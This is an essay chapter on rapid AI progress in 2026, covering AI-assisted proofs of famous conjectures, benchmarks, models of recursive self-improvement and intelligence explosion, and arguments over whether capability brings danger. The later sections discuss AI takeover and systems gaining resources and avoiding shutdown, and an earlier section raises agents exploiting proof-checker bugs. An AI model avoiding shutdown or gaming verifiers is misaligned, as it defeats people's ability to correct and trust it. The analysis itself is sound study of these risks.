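
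### Five famous problems in seven months

Board games may be a special case, because they have fixed rules and a quick result. Research mathematics is a harder test because, although people can check a proof, they can't tell in advance which ideas it will need or whether one exists.

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found a way to scale the grid that gives n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ)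 pairs, for infinitely many *n* and a fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

The proof builds on Erdős's own idea. The points of a grid can stand for the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Some circles centered on a grid point pass through very many other grid points. The steps from the center to those points all have the same length, and the same steps can be taken from other grid points, so a large grid contains many pairs at that distance. Shrinking the grid makes the distance 1. The model replaced these numbers with a sequence of more and more complicated number systems, which contain far more steps of length 1, and projected the result onto the plane.

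OpenAI's staff gave the model the problem in a collection of Erdős problems they were using to test it. Nine mathematicians outside the company checked the answer and found a simpler version of the proof. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, report that the model generated the mathematics in one shot and that people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Later, *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) described a group of agents, running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, that independently arrived at the central design of the same construction. The researchers who ran the experiment already knew the problem had been solved, but the result makes it less likely that OpenAI's model was just lucky.

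In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. The counterexample is a map in three dimensions.

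In this case people asked the question and checked the answer. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz note in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that Alpöge's announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work leading to the map. The day after the announcement, they verified the counterexample with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs step by step. Others had already verified it with Lean, a programming language used for the same purpose. A person can also check it by computing its Jacobian determinant and finding two inputs that give the same output. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that the counterexample is very quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it.

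On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down in a finite time. OpenAI's solution constructs a flow that breaks down under a designed outside force, and the prize rules allow such a force. Klainerman reports that as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it, using many millions of dollars' worth of computing.

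According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), OpenAI put its results fully into Lean. Klainerman cites a paper that found discrepancies between the written argument and the Lean version, so the written argument may need repair. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had been working on the problem with AI, following an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had begun. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's.

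In October, OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about problems that take too long to solve perfectly. Suppose someone wants to divide the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the largest possible number of such links. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

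OpenAI released a Lean version along with the proof. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof uses a completely new construction. The proof was part of a mass release of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt, according to a count cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

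### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous problem, the Riemann hypothesis, took more human help. It dates from 1859 and implies that a fairly simple formula predicts how many prime numbers are below any number *x*, with an error not much larger than the square root of *x*. For instance, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula is off by about 38,000. In August, Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that Claude couldn't prove the hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. Alpöge released a proof on November 20, when forecasters still expected one around 2035.

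Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's description of who did what. Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

He gives one example for specialists. Mathematicians had long known how to prove a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system by counting the same zero many times. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repeated counting. Ideas from the simplified setting led the two of them to try to imitate it with a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested making the chain as long as the square root of the length of the sum they were estimating. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.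 Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* concludes that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the AI.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so nobody could check it by reading. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they did it in a day:

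1. They confirmed that the formal statement was the right one. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output.
3. Two independent tools compared the theorem it proves with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
4. Several proof checkers, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

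The fourth step used several programs because any one of them might contain a bug. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He has never seen an agent do this without instructions. He also wrote one of the two checkers that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

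So the hypothesis is true, but people don't yet understand why. One expert told Quanta that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the argument massively.

### Is proving theorems the same as having ideas?

Klainerman, writing in October, accepted that many of AI's proofs were correct but denied that they show machines overtaking mathematicians. He argued that the creative core of mathematics is inventing concepts, and that mathematicians use proof to confirm what they have discovered. His best example is the general equation of degree five. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no formula built from arithmetic and roots can solve it. Évariste Galois then explained why by relating the question to the symmetries of the solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten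 Abel's original proof, while Galois's theory transformed algebra.

Klainerman argues that AI works best where people have already formulated the question and developed the concepts. Training improves a system's score on an objective that somebody has written down, and he asks what objective would have led to algebra, calculus or quantum mechanics. He also thinks the Navier–Stokes solution teaches us little about real fluids, because the flows it constructs are highly unphysical.

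Jacob Tsimerman expects the opposite. He is one of the nine mathematicians who checked the unit distance proof, and in July he won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. In his lecture at the award congress, he predicted that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years and would propose new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls this prediction irresponsible, particularly because of its effect on young mathematicians.

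The unit distance result fits Klainerman's account fairly well. Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, points out that to find it, a person would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove something Erdős believed, persist with unusual number systems, and know the right part of number theory. The AI did all four, but the theory it used already existed. Bloom adds that the proof contains no powerful new geometric tools.

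Tim Gowers, who also took part, at first misheard the news and thought the model had *proved* the conjecture. He spent an evening adjusting his view of the world, and was relieved to learn the next morning that it had found a counterexample. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer reaching a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. To make this more exact, he suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints contain *k* bits of information and the expert then needs time *t* to finish, the difficulty is roughly

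2^k + t

because someone without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. Ten bits mean about a thousand attempts, and forty bits mean about a trillion. A patient machine that knows the whole literature therefore has a big advantage when the hints are short, and Gowers guessed that for the unit distance problem they were. But he didn't expect this to protect mathematicians for long. He bet that AI would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss afterwards as easier than they had looked.

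He seems to have been right within six months. Moshkovitz's comment on the Unique Games proof describes an invention, and Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude, says that Claude's suggestion about the length of the chain was one of many that amazed him. Even in May, the number theorist Arul Shankar, another of the nine, thought the unit distance paper showed that AI models could have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Klainerman himself allows that a proof can settle a conjecture through a new conceptual idea. But AI hasn't yet clearly produced anything like Galois's theory, which other people use to understand problems it wasn't designed for.

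It may be too early to look for one. Galois died in 1832, his main work didn't appear in print until 1846, and mathematicians took decades to absorb it. The AI proofs are a few weeks or months old, and the largest of them is unreadable. Better evidence would be a definition that an AI proposed and mathematicians adopted because it helped them with other problems. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at building theories and asking interesting questions too.

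Klainerman's distinction matters for the future of his profession, but it is weaker evidence that machines stop at the human level. Generations of excellent mathematicians tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and would have been happy with even an ugly proof.

### Exams and paid work

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks, cover many more problems than the few famous ones. FrontierMath, which Epoch AI introduced in November 2024, consists of unpublished problems that can take specialists hours or days. At first the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. By September 2026 the best models solved 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026).

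For a human comparison, Epoch AI gave 23 FrontierMath problems to eight teams of mathematicians in 2025. The average team solved 19% in four and a half hours, and the eight teams together solved 35%. The teams had little time and a different selection of problems from the AI systems, so the results aren't strictly comparable. Still, no individual knows every field that FrontierMath covers, and breadth of knowledge is one way these systems clearly exceed any person.

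Unlike exam questions, most work has no single correct answer. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as product designs, architectural plans and animated videos. Evaluators compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and count how often it is at least as good. When the index was introduced, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

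A score of 41.3% is below the professional level. A second freelancer of the same ability would presumably do at least as well as the first on about half the projects, and on more than half if many pairs were equally good. The index also leaves out work that depends on dealing with a client or a team. But the score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, and nothing in the record suggests it will stop at parity. AI systems could also become useful before then, since a user can ask for several attempts and keep the best.

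Machines are further behind in physical work. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reported that robots succeeded at only about 12% of household tasks. That figure may already be out of date, but the general pattern is old. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to get computers to play draughts like an adult than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. A language model can learn from an enormous amount of text, but nobody has recorded people doing laundry on anything like that scale. A robot also can't undo a mistake like dropping a glass, whereas a program can abandon a failed proof and start again.

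Machines also fail at some tasks that require no physical skill. Mowshowitz shows Claude estimating a 0.05% chance that somebody would prove the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window, and calling anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Claude later recognised that its biggest mistake was not considering that someone might be asking because it had already been proved. Many people with no knowledge of mathematics would have found the question suspicious.

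### What a score can show

The chess ratings, the proofs and the freelance projects are all evidence that progress doesn't generally stop at the human level, but they don't combine into one measure of how far machines have passed it. An 800-point lead in chess has no equivalent in product design. Even in a single field, the type of test limits what we can learn. Elo ratings can keep rising as long as programs keep beating one another, whereas a benchmark score can't exceed 100%. If one model scores 94% on FrontierMath, a far better model can score at most six points higher.

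Open problems don't have that ceiling, but results on them are subject to selection bias. OpenAI tried its model on a collection of Erdős problems, and the one it solved became news. Perhaps people had neglected the approach that worked, as Bloom suggests they had with unit distances. The Riemann hypothesis is much stronger evidence in this respect. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that people had named it as a warning sign long in advance, whereas after the earlier results one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

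The number of agents and the cost of running them further complicate the comparison. If 10,000 agents solve a problem that individual mathematicians failed to solve, the agents as a group have done better, but a single agent might not be better than a single mathematician. The result is more like a large, well-funded institute outperforming a professor. For someone worried about what AI can do, the group's performance may matter more, provided its owners can afford to run it.

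Klainerman asks whether AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that taught itself chess as well as Go, is more intelligent than the engineers who built it. It plays both games better than all of them, by a margin that Elo's formula can express, but it can't write any of its own code.

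## Whether AI would go on to improve itself

Unlike AlphaZero, some newer systems write most of the code at the companies that build them. Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Recursive self-improvement is AI helping to build better AI, which in turn builds even better AI. If this process speeds up, the result is an intelligence explosion. People who expect machines to go from about our level to far beyond it usually expect it to happen this way.

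### Good's argument and the step it skips

Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. If people could design the first such machine, that machine could design a better one, and so on, until human intelligence is "left far behind".

The conclusion needs more than a series of improvements. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving forever. Every machine improves on its designer, but none is more than about 21% better than the first. Good's argument also leaves out how long each step takes.

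Chalmers proposed a premise that would fill the gap. Under his "proportionality thesis", a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Whether anything like this is true depends on how quickly research gets harder.

### A model with one unknown

Suppose AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed. Software efficiency is how much a program can do with a given amount of computing. When it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

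To double efficiency, the researchers have to multiply cumulative effort by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But twice as many researchers are doing the work, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, and progress speeds up. If r = 0.7, each takes about 1.35 times as long, and progress slows down even though AI is improving itself the whole time. The dividing line is r = 1. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, and the time they take depends enormously on r:

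| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | 9,000 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 1.3 years |

The lowest and highest values in the table come from *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden of Forethought. It gives a best guess of 1.2 for r at the time when AI takes over the research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024), by Besiroglu, Erdil and Ho of Epoch AI, compared improvements in particular kinds of software with the work that went into them. It estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. The best evidence on r therefore falls on both sides of 1, and none of it comes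 from AI doing research on AI.

The model also can't hold forever. At r = 1.2, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 4.6 years, which is impossible. r must fall below 1 as software approaches its limits, so the outcome depends on how many doublings happen first. Forethought roughly estimates that software could improve by twelve factors of ten, which would allow about forty doublings.

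Even if an AI's efficiency grew explosively, its ability might not. Genewein and colleagues consider it possible that each tenfold increase in efficiency adds only the same fixed gain in ability. Ten doublings of efficiency, roughly a thousandfold increase, would then bring about three such gains.

### Do good ideas run out?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the proportionality thesis in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He says ideas get harder to find because researchers pick the easy ones first. His best-known evidence comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who studied Moore's law, the doubling of components per chip about every two years. By the 2010s, each doubling required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

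In the model, though, this example supports the case for an explosion. An 18-fold increase is about four doublings of the workforce, and over the same period chip density doubled about twenty times. If cumulative effort grew about as fast as the workforce, r was about 5. Ideas became much harder to find, but progress would still have accelerated if the number of researchers had grown in proportion to chip density. Chips aren't software, and each new generation also needed expensive factories, so we can't use this value to estimate r for AI research. But the example does show that diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion.

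Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in hardware has brought only roughly linear improvement in fields such as chess and weather forecasting. This partly depends on the scale used to measure improvement, as Ord's comparison of chess ratings with the odds of winning shows. But the objection still applies to weather forecasting, where people care about extra days of warning and each tenfold increase in computing adds few of them.

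*The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (Chollet, 2017) argues that science is already a self-improving system, since it produces computers and instruments that help scientists. The number of scientists has also grown exponentially, yet Chollet thinks scientific progress has been about linear. He expects AI research to run into the same friction.

The feedback in science is slow, however. A discovery in physics doesn't create more physicists, who take decades to raise and train, whereas a more efficient AI can run as extra copies the same day. Feedback has also sped up economic growth in the past. The world economy once took a thousand years or more to double, but by the late twentieth century it took about twenty years. Growth hasn't sped up since then, which fits Chollet's view better.

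### Waiting for people, experiments and chips

The model assumes that twice as many researchers do research twice as fast, but some of the work may not speed up at all. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, from computer engineering. If coding is half of a project and AI makes it instantaneous, the project goes only twice as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a case in which Claude wrote so much code that the people reviewing it became the constraint.

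Even people who study these delays closely disagree about how much they matter. Anthropic estimated that its staff's productivity gain would have to be roughly ten times what the company had observed to double overall progress. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* that speeding up the staff's work about fivefold would be enough.

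Experiments are a harder limit, because researchers learn whether an idea works by training models on chips, and a million AI researchers would have to share the same fixed supply of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether more research labour can make up for scarce computing. It could in one version of their model, but not in another that accounted for experiments near the frontier getting bigger. Both versions are reasonable, so the data don't settle the question.

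AI could loosen this limit if it became better than people at choosing experiments, because the same chips would then produce more progress.

New hardware takes longer because it requires building factories and power stations. This would slow an intelligence explosion that needed more chips, but not one that came from software alone. Other delays affect only what happens outside the laboratory. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes Anthropic's remark that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". That is a reason to expect medicine to change slowly, but AI research doesn't have to wait for drug trials.

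### A process that keeps itself going

Klainerman accepts that AI can improve parts of itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, repeatedly rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes, and AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train the language model it runs on. But he denies that combining such parts produces a self-sustaining process. Chemists can make many of the components of a living cell, but nobody has assembled them into one, partly because reactions that work in isolation can fail when other compounds are present. He considers improving components under human direction radically different from building a system that keeps improving without people.

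The comparison points to something nobody has demonstrated. But chemists have to start a cell from nothing, whereas AI development is already a working process with people in it. Companies can hand steps over to AI one at a time while the process keeps running. Even if the last few steps prove impossible to hand over, progress would still be faster than before, though the steps people still did would limit the speedup, as Amdahl's law describes.

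Conitzer, a computer scientist, tested this on a small scale as an ordinary user. In one prompt, he asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch, and it did so without further help. When he asked it to improve the result, it tried many changes, with some success. The new model was far weaker than the system that built it, as one would expect with so little computing power. The test shows that AI can carry out the steps, but not that it can improve the best models in ways people have missed.

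### What the companies' measurements found in 2026

Companies began publishing figures on this in 2026, and the figures conflict. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that AI does most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, one copy of Claude looked into how staff carried them out, and another graded the degree of automation. No task was fully autonomous. Claude was in effect grading its own importance. The share of tasks it leads is also a poor measure of the speed of development, because the tasks that people still do may be the ones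 that limit the pace.

To measure how fast Anthropic was improving its models, staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at the company, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index combining many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

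METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the change, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure. The company had said in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report.

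The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also doubled once, but in late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic just adopted the same technique later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* supports the first part of this explanation, since progress sped up on three of its four measures at about the time reasoning models appeared. METR's own figure drops to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, roughly as one would expect if Anthropic had been catching up.

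Another forum user, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-time jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits well. These critics can't rule out a contribution from AI, but the public data can be explained without one as large as METR guessed.

Before a language model learns to solve problems or follow instructions, it learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports losses on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early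 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

Again there is an explanation that doesn't involve AI doing research. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research at once, and had plenty of unused computing power. An executive had described the model released around the time of the break in much the same way. If gw is right, the steep fall should end once the backlog is gone.

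Falling loss isn't the same as growing ability, either. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Broader indices of capability also don't show the same break. In a December 5 note, METR researchers suggested that models differ in how well they use long answers, which could explain the mismatch. Techkoll, in its Swedish report on the note, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), stresses that this is only a hypothesis.

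### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's report changed some prominent forecasts within days. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had written in August that its expectations hadn't changed much (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, then gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one.

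On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect it in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They had estimated from METR's report that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

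The group used several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR's report influenced the group more than any other source and several of the methods depend on figures from Anthropic. If nostalgebraist is right about what caused the speed-up, most of these dates are too early. The group also said that it had published quickly and might have made modelling errors.

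In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He reports that the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz thinks forecasters were right to shorten their timelines and should have done much of it months earlier, though he worries that some are now overreacting. He warns that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can shift the dates dramatically, as the table of values for r also shows.

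### How to tell an explosion from fast progress

In an explosion, the rate of progress keeps rising without a matching rise in chips, spending or staff. If progress doubles in speed once and then stays at the new rate, AI has become a very good tool, but there is no explosion. So far, none of these measures shows more than one speed-up for the same company. OpenAI's capability scores began rising faster in 2024 and its loss began falling faster in 2026, while Anthropic's capability scores began rising faster in late 2025.

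These explanations lead to different predictions for 2027. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, its loss should soon fall more slowly. If Anthropic was late to reasoning models, its progress should continue at about the present rate. If AI is driving the research, progress should speed up again as better models take over more of it, and the companies whose AI does the most research should pull ahead. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

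A company could also test this more directly by giving AI-only teams and mixed teams of people and AI the same fixed computing power for a research project, then comparing their progress. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether the AI-only teams' advantage was growing. Counting the AI's work as research effort would also give an estimate of r from AI research itself.

*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that almost all the evidence depends on what companies choose to release. The model also suggests that early acceleration would be hard to detect. At r = 1.2, if the first doubling took six months, the second would take 5.3 months, a difference much too small to see in data as noisy as METR's. The fifth would take less than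 four months, which might be noticeable, but by the end of it software would already be 32 times as efficient as at the start.

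## Whether greater capability means danger

AI that sped up its own development would become more capable, but a more capable machine isn't necessarily a dangerous one. Stockfish plays chess far better than any person and has never harmed anyone. People who expect superintelligence to be dangerous therefore need an argument that connects capability to danger. The usual argument doesn't require machines to be conscious, to hate people or to break down.

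### From goals to harm

The argument is roughly this:

1. A system of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal.
2. Most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
3. Training doesn't reliably produce the goals that developers intend.
4. Therefore, a system far more capable than people could pursue a goal nobody intended, with both a reason to stop people from interfering and the ability to do it.

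Bostrom calls the independence of intelligence and goals the orthogonality thesis. For example, if a programmer reverses one sign in the way a chess program scores positions, the same search looks for ways to lose instead of ways to win, and it is no less powerful.

A superintelligence could work out what is right and still not do it, just as some intelligent people commit crimes they know are wrong. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a catalogue of objections to the idea of AI risk, lists some people's hope that it would do what is right as "Superintelligence is Benevolence". However, the orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible, and engineers may be much more likely to build some than others. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing about right and wrong, so we shouldn't expect their goals to be a random draw from all possible goals.

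A simple calculation illustrates the claim about resources and shutdown. Suppose a machine can end up in ten situations. It has to stay on to reach nine of them, and in the tenth it is off. If its goal is equally likely to rank any of the ten highest, staying on is the best choice in nine cases out of ten. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general version, in which most goals favour keeping many options open. Their proof assumes ideal planners with evenly distributed goals, and trained systems meet neither condition. A modest goal, such as booking one train ticket by noon, also gives a machine less reason to gather resources or avoid shutdown. A goal that included accepting correction would give it a reason to let people switch it off.

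Training has produced the wrong goal in some well-known cases. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a program that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. It learned to run to the right, where the coin had been during training. Another program seemed to recognise pneumonia in X-rays but had partly learned to recognise which hospital took them. Both did well in training because the rule they learned gave the same results there as the rule their makers wanted.

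If such a system did serious harm, it would probably do so out of indifference, like the engineer in Hawking's example who floods an anthill by building a dam. People have wiped out many species by clearing their habitat, without any hostility toward them. But the engineer succeeds only because the ants can't stop him. The argument therefore assumes both that the machine has the wrong goal and that it is much more powerful than people, and critics have disputed both assumptions.

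### Intelligence without ambition

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that fear of AI confuses intelligence with motivation. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he describes intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, whatever that goal is. He argues that people are both intelligent and prone to dominate one another because they evolved by natural selection, which is a competition, and that engineers don't have to build the desire to dominate into a machine. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the same case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), writing that intelligence no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do.

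Pinker's distinction is very close to the orthogonality thesis. He and Bostrom agree that intelligence doesn't determine goals, but Pinker concludes that we have no reason to expect hostile goals, and Bostrom that we have no reason to expect friendly ones. The argument for danger also doesn't assume a drive to dominate, since Russell's point about shutdown applies even to a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee.

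LeCun replied to Russell in a 2019 online debate that only a very foolish engineer would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards. He expects engineers to correct a machine's objectives as they discover problems, much as legislators correct laws. This offers little reassurance about today's AI systems, because their goals come out of training instead of being written down by engineers, and nobody can read them off afterwards. LeCun accepts that language models are hard to control. He wants to replace them with machines that have objectives and guardrails built in, so his optimism is mostly about machines unlike those the leading companies are training.

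Pinker also argues that a machine able to outwit humanity wouldn't misunderstand an order, because understanding what a speaker means is part of intelligence. That seems right, and it is a good objection to stories in which a machine destroys the world by taking an instruction too literally. It is a weaker objection to the argument from training, because a system can understand exactly what people meant and still do something else.

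### Power depends on more than intelligence

Even a machine with bad goals is harmless if it can't do much. In their influential essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species". They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they aren't calling AI unimportant. Their thesis is a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat AI.

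They argue that danger comes from power, the ability to change the world, and that intelligence provides only some of that power. An AI system's power also depends on the equipment, money and authority people give it. A company would normally try a system on unimportant work before letting it run anything important, and a system that misread instructions or lacked common sense would fail at the unimportant work first.

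These steps also take time. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan distinguishes four stages: the invention of a method (such as a language model), the development of products that use it (such as an AI code editor), their early adoption, and people's later adaptation to them. Each stage gives people a chance to notice problems. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish says the main disagreement appears in a figure from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, which compares two routes from greater capability to loss of control. People who expect superintelligence think capability brings power more or less automatically, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor see a gap between the two in which people can act.

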